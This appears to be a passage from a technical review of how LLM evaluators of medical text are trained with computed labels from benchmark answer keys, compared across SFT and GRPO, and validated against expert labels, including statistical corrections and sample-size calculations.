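A program can label the training data for medical tasks that have an answer key and a fixed way to score answers against it. A developer can alter the correct answer and use the program to compute how much worse each altered version is. Anyone can check these labels by running the program again. MedVAL also introduces errors into good text, but it needs a model to rate how bad they are.

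De Oliveira and colleagues labelled pairs of answers this way to train the 8-billion-parameter evaluator mentioned earlier. They used five existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | How the program alters an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | Copy out the phrases in a trial's abstract that name its population, intervention, comparison and outcomes | Adds or deletes phrases | F1 against the key, averaged over the four categories |
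| MedCalc-Bench | Find the values in a patient's note that a given formula needs | Changes the numbers | Squared error of the formula's result |
| MedBullets, MedQA, PubMedQA | Choose an answer to an exam-style question | Substitutes a wrong option | Right or wrong |

Answers to the first two tasks can be partly correct. Answers to the exam questions are all-or-nothing.

### From an answer key to ranked pairs

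For PICO and MedCalc-Bench, the program makes several versions of the answer to each question and ranks them by score. It then picks two, and the one with the better score becomes the gold choice. The number of places between them, called the rank gap, sets the difficulty, because versions closer in rank are usually harder to tell apart. The program divides each question's possible gaps into three bands (hard, medium and easy) and discards pairs whose scores are within 0.05 of each other. For exam questions, it pairs the right option with a wrong one and doesn't use difficulty bands.

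Controlling difficulty is useful because good generators often produce answers of similar quality. An evaluator trained only on obvious mistakes may not help choose between those answers.

When two answers have close scores, a single word can decide which is labeled better. One published PICO example comes from a trial of two nasal devices for hay fever. One answer lists "Turbuhaler" among the interventions, and the other lists "Turbuhaler device". Only "Turbuhaler" matches the key exactly, so the first answer scores 0.26 and the second 0.21. The instructions call for phrases as short as possible, so the label follows the stated criterion, but few readers of the trial would care about the difference. The key is also debatable. It lists no comparison, although the trial compared two devices, so both answers lose marks for including a comparison.

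### An exact label with no clinical weight

The published MedCalc example asks for creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. For a man, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is

$$\text{clearance}=\frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{creatinine}}$$

The patient is 71 and has a creatinine level of 1.42 mg/dL. He weighs 59 kg, but the question requires the ideal weight for his height, 52.35 kg, which gives a clearance of 35.33 mL/min. The program changed the weight to 52.7 kg, which gives 35.57 mL/min. The table adds two invented mistakes to show how the ranking works.

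| Rank | Mistake | Clearance (mL/min) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 35.33 | 0 |
| 2 | Weight of 52.7 kg | 35.57 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Actual weight, 59 kg | 39.82 | 20 |
| 4 | Age of 17 instead of 71 | 62.98 | 765 |

Four answers make six pairs. Three have a rank gap of 1 and count as hard, two have a gap of 2 and count as medium, and one has a gap of 3 and counts as easy.

The published pair consists of ranks 1 and 2. Its label is exact, because only 35.33 is correct, but the difference from 35.57 doesn't matter clinically. Doctors use creatinine clearance mainly to adjust drug doses, with cut-offs at round numbers such as 30 or 50 mL/min, so both results would lead to the same dose. MedCalc-Bench accepts any numerical answer within 5% of the key, here 33.6 to 37.1, and would mark both as correct.

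The pair stays in the data because its squared error is just over the threshold of 0.05. When one of the two answers is correct, that threshold removes pairs in which the other answer is off by less than about 0.22, in whatever unit the formula uses. It therefore keeps a trivial error in kidney function but would discard an error of 0.2 m² in an adult's body surface area, which is more than 10%.

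The rank gap is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The answers ranked 3 and 4 count as a hard pair, although they differ by 23 mL/min. Because each label records only which answer is better, the evaluator loses as much reward for choosing 35.57 over 35.33 as for choosing a clearance calculated for a 17-year-old. A developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping only pairs with one answer within a clinically acceptable margin and one outside it.

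### When the answer key is wrong

Computed labels also inherit any errors in the answer key. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the answer key of MedCalc-Bench. GPT-4 had extracted the values from each patient's note, and scripts had computed the results. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro redo each calculation five times, with web search and a code tool, and generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed.

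At least 27% of the 1,047 test answers appeared to be wrong or impossible to compute. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, and agreed with the new answer key on 37 and with the original on 10.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect on training by using GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B to calculate the scores, one with each key. On the 50 physician-checked cases, the copy trained on the new key averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. These cases were chosen because the keys disagreed on them, so the effect on typical cases is probably smaller. The audit covers the benchmark's first release, but de Oliveira and colleagues used a later one, which may have fewer errors.

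PubMedQA has a different weakness. An algorithm turned research abstracts into its yes-or-no training questions and took the answers from negation words, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Distillation*. When they used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions, doubling the number of PubMedQA questions from 1,200 to 2,400 left the model's average exam accuracy at about 56%. Doubling the number of MedQA questions, which come from the US medical licensing exam, raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%.

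### One model trained in four ways

De Oliveira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

- The first had no further training.
- The second had SFT on about 48,000 explanations and verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6. Some compared two answers and some scored one at a time. A filter kept only those in the right format that agreed with the computed labels.
- The third had GRPO on about 27,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise.
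- The fourth had the same SFT followed by the same GRPO.

The test had 3,107 held-out pairs. The evaluators received no reference answers and judged each pair three times, with the majority verdict counting.

| Benchmark | Test pairs | Untrained | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 187 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
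| MedCalc-Bench | 839 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| *Average, partly correct answers* | 1,026 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MedBullets | 308 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| *Average, exam questions* | 2,081 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
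| *Average of all five* | 3,107 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

SFT followed by GRPO had the best average of the four, at 0.81. It gained 0.09 on the tasks with partly correct answers but only 0.02 on exam questions. It matched the best commercial models on PICO and PubMedQA and was about 20 points behind them on MedBullets and MedQA. GRPO alone made the model worse on every benchmark, by 0.06 on average.

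The benefit of adding GRPO to SFT depends on how the results are averaged. The overall average gives PICO's 187 pairs as much weight as MedQA's 1,273. If every pair counts equally, SFT alone and SFT with GRPO both get about 79% right. Adding GRPO raised accuracy by 6 points on PICO and 4 on MedCalc-Bench but lowered it by 4 on MedQA, so a developer who mainly grades exam-style answers might do better to stop after SFT.

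On PICO and MedCalc-Bench together, accuracy rose with the rank gap for every evaluator:

| Difficulty | Test pairs | Untrained | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 439 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 440 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Easy | 147 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

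So the rank gap tracks difficulty on average, despite odd cases like ranks 3 and 4 above. The best models still missed 28% of the hard pairs. Some of the missed pairs may resemble the published kidney example, where a sensible judge has little reason to prefer either answer, and in others the answer key may be wrong. The study doesn't report how many of the hard pairs differ by a clinically meaningful amount.

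All the test pairs came from the same programs as the training pairs, so the test left out the cases that matter most in practice. When an answer key exists, a program can grade the answers without an evaluator. An evaluator is useful for new abstracts and notes that have no key, and for the mistakes that real generators make, which may look nothing like a weight that is off by 350 grams. A developer could test an evaluator on such mistakes by having several models do the PICO task on abstracts that have a key and pairing their answers.

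### Stable verdicts and readable verdicts

De Oliveira and colleagues also measured two practical problems. The first is inconsistency, which is the share of pairs the evaluator got right in some of the three runs but not in all. The second is output with no readable verdict, which an automated system can't use. They report this as a share of the evaluator's errors.

| | Untrained | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
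|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in some runs only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Errors with no readable verdict | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The combination did best of the four on both measures, but the differences are small. Stability also does not indicate accuracy, since on PICO the version trained with GRPO alone was the most stable of the four, at 0.03, and the least accurate.

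The three runs don't test whether a verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped. De Oliveira and colleagues put the answers in random order but report no results for the same pair in both orders, which could hide a serious problem. In *J1*, the source of the GRPO recipe, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the untrained model changed its verdict on 44% of pairs in a general test when they swapped the answers. Rewarding the model only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 29%.

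Another remedy is to train a pointwise evaluator, which scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. Labels on pairs are enough to train one. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the model when it gave the better answer the higher score. The resulting evaluator scored the better answer higher in 54% of pairs, while the best pairwise version chose correctly in both orders in 44%.

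### Does GRPO need medical training first?

De Oliveira and colleagues conclude from the failure of GRPO alone that reinforcement learning for biomedical judging "needs a domain prior", meaning a grounding in the field that SFT provides. Their experiment can't show this, because SFT changed several things at once. Claude's explanations contained medical facts, but they also showed how to judge by setting out criteria, working out an ideal answer and comparing both responses with it. They also showed how to handle these five tasks. To separate the effect of medical content from that of judging style, the study would have needed a model trained with SFT on non-medical explanations before GRPO.

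Output format can explain little of the accuracy lost with GRPO alone. The published figures imply that unreadable verdicts rose from about 0.6% to 1.2% of all test pairs, while accuracy fell by 6 points. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) does describe experiments with a card game and a navigation task in which SFT prepared a model for reinforcement learning by stabilising its output format.

Missing medical knowledge doesn't explain the loss well either. A model that lacks the knowledge to judge should fail to improve, but this one got worse at what the training rewarded, on test pairs built like the training pairs. This suggests a problem with the training, which perhaps led the model to favour one answer position. De Oliveira and colleagues also tried Qwen models with the same training software, but left them out because many outputs broke the required format. The results therefore come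 from a single base model, with only one reported run of each recipe.

Other studies have used GRPO without SFT successfully:

| Study | Base model | Task | Before | After GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Judging general answers (RewardBench) | 69.5% | 85.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Answering medical exam questions (MedQA) | – | 15.5 points higher |

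The first result is compatible with the need for a domain prior, since Llama may already know enough about everyday questions and maths to learn to judge them. The second is harder to reconcile with that need, because the same model improved in medicine without SFT, from only 1,200 questions. But it learned to answer questions, which may be easier than learning to judge answers, and the training updated all its weights, whereas de Oliveira and colleagues used LoRA. The French evaluator also became more accurate with GRPO alone, but stricter grading could explain that.

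There is also evidence that starting with SFT helps outside medicine. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to judge general answers. GRPO with a detailed prompt raised the model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 90.8%, and adding SFT on explanations by stronger models before GRPO raised it to 91.4%. SFT can therefore help without medical content, though the gain here was small. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO alone became unstable, and the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. A similar collapse could explain the loss in the biomedical study, but that study's training curves aren't published.

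One example shows that general SFT can teach an evaluator to check facts, but not the domain knowledge it needs to check them correctly. Two chatbots had listed the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The evaluator trained with GRPO alone chose the longer, tidier list. The one that also had SFT made accuracy its main criterion and chose the other list, partly because it judged vision loss untypical of the disease. This was an error, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

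However, more SFT doesn't always prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that imitates its examples too closely produces less varied outputs, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. This might be why GRPO after SFT lowered accuracy on MedQA, but the study didn't measure how varied the outputs were.

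### Medical knowledge that a small model lacks

Training helped most on tasks where the evaluator could find the evidence in its input, and this difference between tasks gives a better indication of what the small model lacks. In PICO and MedCalc-Bench, the phrases and values are in the text, and the prompt supplies the formula. In one MedBullets example, a man has a headache, nausea and a firm, painful eye, and the evaluator must choose between acetazolamide and clopidogrel. The text doesn't name the disease, so to choose acetazolamide the evaluator has to recognise acute glaucoma and know how doctors treat it.

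A rough calculation supports this. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, report that Llama-3.1-8B answers 68.1% of MedQA questions and 47.1% of MedBullets questions correctly by itself. Suppose an evaluator picks the right option whenever the model could have answered the question, and otherwise guesses between the two. It would then be right on

$$0.681+\frac{0.319}{2}\approx 84\%$$

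of MedQA pairs and 74% of MedBullets pairs. The best trained versions reached 82% and 73%. They were therefore judging about as well as the model's own ability to answer would allow, and training doesn't seem to have raised that limit. The estimate is crude, because some of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses and a choice between two options is easier than one among four or five.

Some of this shortfall may come from poor use of existing knowledge. The 1,200 questions that Liu and colleagues used can't have taught Llama much medicine, so part of the 15.5-point gain must have come from better use of knowledge it already had. If a small evaluator is poor at judging answers to exam-style questions, a developer could therefore train it to answer such questions before training it to judge. If that fails, the evaluator probably needs a larger base model, or reference answers and source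 documents in its prompt.

### A small evaluator trained on checked exam answers

Wu and colleagues also computed labels from answer keys, but they labeled whole explanations instead of altered answers. Their system answers medical questions in several rounds. In each round, a language model writes several candidate answers, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the points where the answers conflict, and an evaluator ranks the answers before the next round. The evaluator is ModernBERT, a classifier with 149 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

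The evaluator's training data came from Qwen3-8B, which answered about 14,400 questions from four exam benchmarks 128 times each, with step-by-step reasoning. A program labelled each response as correct if its final option matched the answer key. The training set includes up to eight correct and eight incorrect responses per question, for a total of 148,000 examples that no expert had to label.

Wu and colleagues describe the evaluator as distinguishing factual from hallucinated reasoning, but the labels depend only on whether the final option is correct. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and its explanation is then labeled correct however bad it is.

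Three further benchmarks were not used in the evaluator's training. To isolate the evaluator's effect, Wu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question and compared choosing the most common answer with choosing the one the evaluator scored highest.

| Unseen benchmark | Questions | Most common answer | Evaluator's choice | At least one of the 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | 308 | 51.9% | 56.8% | 78.2% |
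| MMLU-Pro, health questions | 818 | 66.5% | 66.3% | 82.6% |
| NEJM, Israeli board exams | 655 | 56.6% | 53.2% | 77.2% |

The evaluator helped on MedBullets, made no difference on MMLU-Pro and hurt on NEJM. Over all 1,781 questions, it got about nine fewer right than the simple vote. On new questions from the four benchmarks it was trained for, it gained 4.7 points on MedXpertQA and 6.4 on MedExpQA but almost nothing on the two largest. One possible reason for the loss on NEJM is that the evaluator was trained on questions with a single correct option, while NEJM questions can have several and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all of them.

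Only the questions and their format were new in this test. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in both training and testing, so the results don't show how the evaluator would perform on another model's answers.

The full system did better on the unseen benchmarks than either method of choosing among 20 answers, but the trained evaluator contributed little to that gain. With the evaluator, the system scored 59.1% on MedBullets, 70.7% on MMLU-Pro and 60.5% on NEJM. When it instead ranked candidates by Qwen3-8B's uncertainty when generating them, which needs no labels, it scored 57.1%, 70.9% and 60.8%.

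## Test data for showing that an evaluator can be trusted

An evaluator's test score applies only to cases like those in the test. A test set can therefore justify trust in an evaluator only if it resembles the outputs that will be graded and contains enough of the errors the evaluator must catch.

| A test set needs | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Expert labels that played no part in training or in choosing a model or prompt | The score is too high, because the developer kept whichever version happened to suit the test cases |
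| Questions that the evaluator hasn't seen | The evaluator can reuse answers it learned in training, which was worth up to 10 points in the maths experiments by Singh and colleagues |
| Answers from generators absent from the training data, including the ones now in use | The test misses the loss of sensitivity that stronger generators tend to cause |
| Enough serious errors | An evaluator can miss most of them and still score well |
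| Several experts on at least part of the set | The developer can't tell the evaluator's mistakes from disagreement among experts |

The experts should label the cases without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, which could sway them. They also need to check outputs that the evaluator passed, because reviewing only flagged outputs reveals false alarms but not missed errors.

### How many cases a test needs

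If an evaluator agrees with the experts on a share *a* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 90% agreement on 200 cases, the margin is about 4 points either way. Halving it takes 800 cases.

Serious errors need a separate calculation, because they may be a small part of the set. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that an evaluator misses fewer than 5% of unsafe outputs. An evaluator that misses exactly 5% would catch 59 unsafe outputs in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 unsafe outputs without a miss are enough, and 58 are just too few. Each miss raises the number:

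| Misses in the test | Unsafe outputs needed | Outputs to label if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 |

At the $50 per label that Croxford and colleagues estimated for clinical summaries, 1,180 labels would cost $59,000. An evaluator that misses only 1% of unsafe outputs still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing the smallest version of the test, so a developer should plan for more labels than the minimum.

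A cheaper option is to add outputs that are likely to be unsafe, for instance by planting errors. This set still gives usable estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but not of accuracy, precision or kappa, which depend on the base rate. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

These calculations also treat every case as independent. Ten answers to one question, or ten questions from one patient, carry less information than ten unrelated cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, accounts for this by resampling whole papers, which keeps all the data from each paper together. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this 10,000 times. A developer of a clinical evaluator can resample whole questions or patients in the same way.

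### Recovering the true rate from the flagged rate

Once a developer knows an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the error rates that it reports. Let θ be the share of outputs that are truly unsafe and *f* the share that the evaluator flags. The flagged outputs are the unsafe ones that it catches plus the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

$$f=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

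Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). MedVAL-4B, the small evaluator trained on GPT-4o's filtered labels, has a sensitivity of 0.839 and a specificity of 0.752. If it flags 40% of a generator's outputs, the corrected rate is 0.152 / 0.591, or about 26%. The table shows the share it would flag at other true rates.

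| Truly unsafe | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 26% | 40% |
| 61% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |

The raw rate is too high for any generator with fewer than 61% unsafe outputs. It also understates the differences between generators, so an improvement of 10 points in the true rate lowers the raw rate by only 6 points.

The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

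$$\frac{1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}$$

where *n* is the number of outputs that the evaluator graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs with expert labels.

Suppose MedVAL-4B flags 400 of 1,000 new outputs. Correcting this rate for the model's sensitivity and specificity, as measured on 840 expert-labelled outputs, gives 26% with a margin of error of 7 points. With only 100 labelled outputs in the same proportions, the margin would be 16 points. The raw rate of 40% has a margin of only 3 points, but it measures how often MedVAL-4B flags outputs rather than how often experts would.

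Lee and colleagues say that about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. Their evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and it passes 30% of the answers in the test. It would also pass 30% if every answer were wrong, so the corrected score is 0, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a score can't be negative. If the evaluator passed 50% of the answers, the formula above would require about 880 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

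They also suggest dividing the labels unevenly. The developer starts with about ten labelled cases of each kind, roughly estimates both error rates, and then collects more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the 100-label example, the best division is about 77 safe outputs and 23 unsafe ones, which narrows the margin by only a point. This division also leaves far too few unsafe outputs to show that the evaluator rarely misses one.

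### Why the correction fails in another domain

An evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are measured on a particular kind of case, and both can change with the domain. Suppose a hospital uses MedVAL-4B on a new kind of document, where its true sensitivity is 0.60 and its true specificity is 0.85. If 26% of the documents are unsafe, it flags about 27% of them all. If the hospital then applies the correction with the old sensitivity of 0.839 and specificity of 0.752, it gets an estimate of 3%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected 27%.

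A negative result from the correction is one warning sign. With the old specificity, MedVAL-4B should flag at least 24.8% of any set, even one with no unsafe outputs. A lower rate makes the result negative, which means that the old figures don't apply or that the sample is too small. But the example shows that the correction can also give a believable number that is wrong.

This correction stays unbiased if the test cases and the labelled cases differ only in base rate, for instance because a new generator makes fewer errors of the same kinds. Lee and colleagues stress that it stays unbiased when the two sets come from different distributions, but this isn't true if the errors become harder to detect, as they did when Zhou and colleagues gave evaluators answers from stronger generators.

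The evaluator must have the same sensitivity and specificity for every generator, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in any input causes a large error in the result.

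The evaluator's error rates also have to stay constant within a test set if one correction is applied to all of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the study used these figures to correct results for 65,704 pairs. It acknowledges that this assumes both rates are constant across the whole set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can use different error rates for different groups of outputs. That would suit an evaluator that is reliable on drug doses but poor at judging omissions, although each group then needs its own expert labels.

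A safer approach is to label a random sample of the new outputs. Suppose the evaluator flags 40% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe, and experts label a random 200 of the 10,000. In this sample, the evaluator flags 42% and the experts find 28% unsafe. The evaluator's rate is 14 points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 40% minus 14 points, or 26%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't assume that anything carries over from another domain or generator, but it needs new labels for each new generator.

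### The limit on how many expert labels an evaluator can save

If experts have to label some of the outputs anyway, the evaluator is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number they label. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when the evaluator is no more accurate than the generator, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with expert labels can save more than half of the labels. This limit applies in the cases where people most want to save labels.

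The proof depends on ρ, the correlation between the evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts and the experts'. Estimating a generator's score from *n* expert labels alone has a variance of *V*/*n*, where *V* is the variance of a single label. Adding an unlimited number of free verdicts, in the best possible combination, reduces the variance to

$$\frac{V}{n}(1-\rho^2)$$

The evaluator therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². An evaluator whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' reduces it by a quarter.

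A numerical example shows why ρ² can't exceed one half. Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the evaluator judges 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, the evaluator catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 errors are all correct answers that it rejected. Only half of the 200 rejected answers are then wrong. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs about 560. If the generator and the evaluator both become more accurate, the largest possible saving in labels approaches one half.

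Evaluators outside the theorem's conditions may not save much either. MedVAL-4B gets 79% of its verdicts right on its own test set, where 44% of the generators' outputs are unsafe, so it is more accurate than the generators. By the same formula, it would save 34% of the labels, or 8% if only 5% of outputs were unsafe. Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when current leading models judged much weaker ones. Their experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

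The theorem assumes that the labels come from the generator under evaluation. A developer can use fewer new labels by reusing earlier estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but this assumes judge invariance, and checking that assumption also requires labels.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. If an evaluator agrees with experts on 95% of answers, the other 5% could all be bad answers that it passed or all good answers that it rejected. Its score for a generator could be up to 5 points too high or too low. If it scores the better of two generators too low and the worse one too high, a true gap of nearly 10 points could disappear. To be sure of ranking two generators correctly when they differ by 2 points, an evaluator would need to agree with experts on more than 99% of each generator's answers.

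One experiment demonstrates the problem by using answers from GPT-4, which scores 84% on MMLU, as the key. A series of steadily better fictitious models was created by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones. The key ranked these models almost exactly backwards, because where GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude, the corrected answer no longer matched the key and lost a mark.

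### Choosing which outputs experts label

Another way to save labels is to choose carefully which outputs experts label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how well an evaluator agrees with experts. Several other language models first score every output, and the method calculates the evaluator's average agreement with them. It then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the developer can afford to have labelled, and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to its value for the full set. Experts label only that subset.

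The idea is that a subset typical of agreement between models will also be typical of agreement with people. Unell and colleagues tested this with five evaluators on 15 sets of human scores, including MedVAL's. On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than with random selection, and reaching the same precision took 32.5% fewer labels. For one measure of agreement on the MedVAL data, 25 selected labels were as good as 50 random ones. At $500 an hour and five minutes per label, that saves about $1,040.

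A single use of the method is much less certain to help. When results were averaged over 40 trials, it beat random selection in 84% of the combinations of evaluator, dataset and measure, but it did so in only 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in slightly less than half of the individual trials on two of the four measures, though its average error was still lower in most combinations. This suggests that it helps mainly by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample.

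The method also depends on the other models missing different kinds of errors from the evaluator. If they all miss the same kind, a developer can't use their agreement to tell whether a subset contains too many or too few of those errors. The method estimates overall agreement, for which a few dozen labels may be enough. But if 5% of outputs are unsafe, a set of 25 contains only one or two unsafe outputs, so the developer still needs to test sensitivity separately.

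### Agreement and consistency on general benchmarks

Overall agreement can be misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general models as evaluators on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, every model's percentage agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

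Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three labels: first answer better, second answer better, and tie. If all three were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out cases that people called a tie, but the kappas apparently include them. Much of the gap may therefore come from ties, which the evaluators handle badly. Two agreement figures for the same evaluator are comparable only if they cover the same cases.

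A model's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is correct. Kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences on MT-Bench could change a model's rank by several places.

An evaluator can be consistent without being right. Qwen3-8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992, but it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but weaker bias. Repeating a test can't reveal this kind of bias, because the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

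Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone deploys an evaluator:

- Report kappa or a similar measure next to percentage agreement.
- Judge every pair in both orders.
- Repeat the test at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
- If reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

These are sensible minimum checks for a general evaluator, but a clinical evaluator could pass all five and still miss dangerous advice, because none of them requires clinical cases, labels from clinicians, or a separate result for serious errors.

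### Clinical failures behind high agreement

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined what would change if an evaluator replaced a panel of experts. They used German documents from a university hospital and six open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned as evaluators. For each format, they picked one model and prompt that agreed well with the experts.

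| Format | Material | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on several criteria, mostly from 1 to 5 | Summaries of medical reports and nursing records | 57.2% of ratings moved to another category |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | 41.7% of the winners changed |
| Search for errors | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | The evaluator missed 10.2% of major and critical errors |

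The scores looked much better than this on standard measures. On the two sets of summaries, average agreement between the evaluators and the experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The measure penalises a one-point difference only slightly, so an evaluator can score well even if most of its ratings differ from the experts' ratings.

Many of the changes were in the same direction. On average, the chosen evaluator rated the report summaries' conciseness 1.3 points too high, and it also overrated their accuracy. A developer could correct a constant error like this with a few dozen expert labels, as Maia Polo and colleagues did for general text. The 57.2% also includes differences that would arise if a single physician replaced the panel. Physicians' scores often differ too, since the study's benchmark for human raters on the report summaries is an average difference of 0.53 points.

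For discharge summaries, the experts preferred the human-written text in 84.6% of comparisons, and the evaluator preferred it in 66.3%. When the order of the two texts changed, all the evaluators were more likely to switch to the model's text than to the human's. With only 35 pairs, the share of pairs whose winner changed could plausibly be between 27% and 58%.

The missed errors are the most serious result for patients. Even for the evaluator that caught the most errors, the 95% interval for the share missed runs from 5% to 18%, and that evaluator also raised many false alarms. With the same type of prompt, MedGemma-27B, the only model with extra medical training, caught 13% of the errors. The experts' labels were deliberately strict. A section counted as containing an error if either of two oncologists marked one, so some of the misses may be errors that one of the oncologists also overlooked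 or judged minor.

Pakull and colleagues also report that the evaluators diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This is partly a result of the measure, which compares the evaluator's ratings with the spread of human ratings. A single rating fits a wide spread more easily than a narrow one. However, the average error in points fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

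A prompt that helped in one format could hurt in another. Adding the detailed rules from the human raters' training made every model's scores less accurate but helped four of the six models catch more errors. A developer therefore has to test an evaluator in the format in which it will be used.

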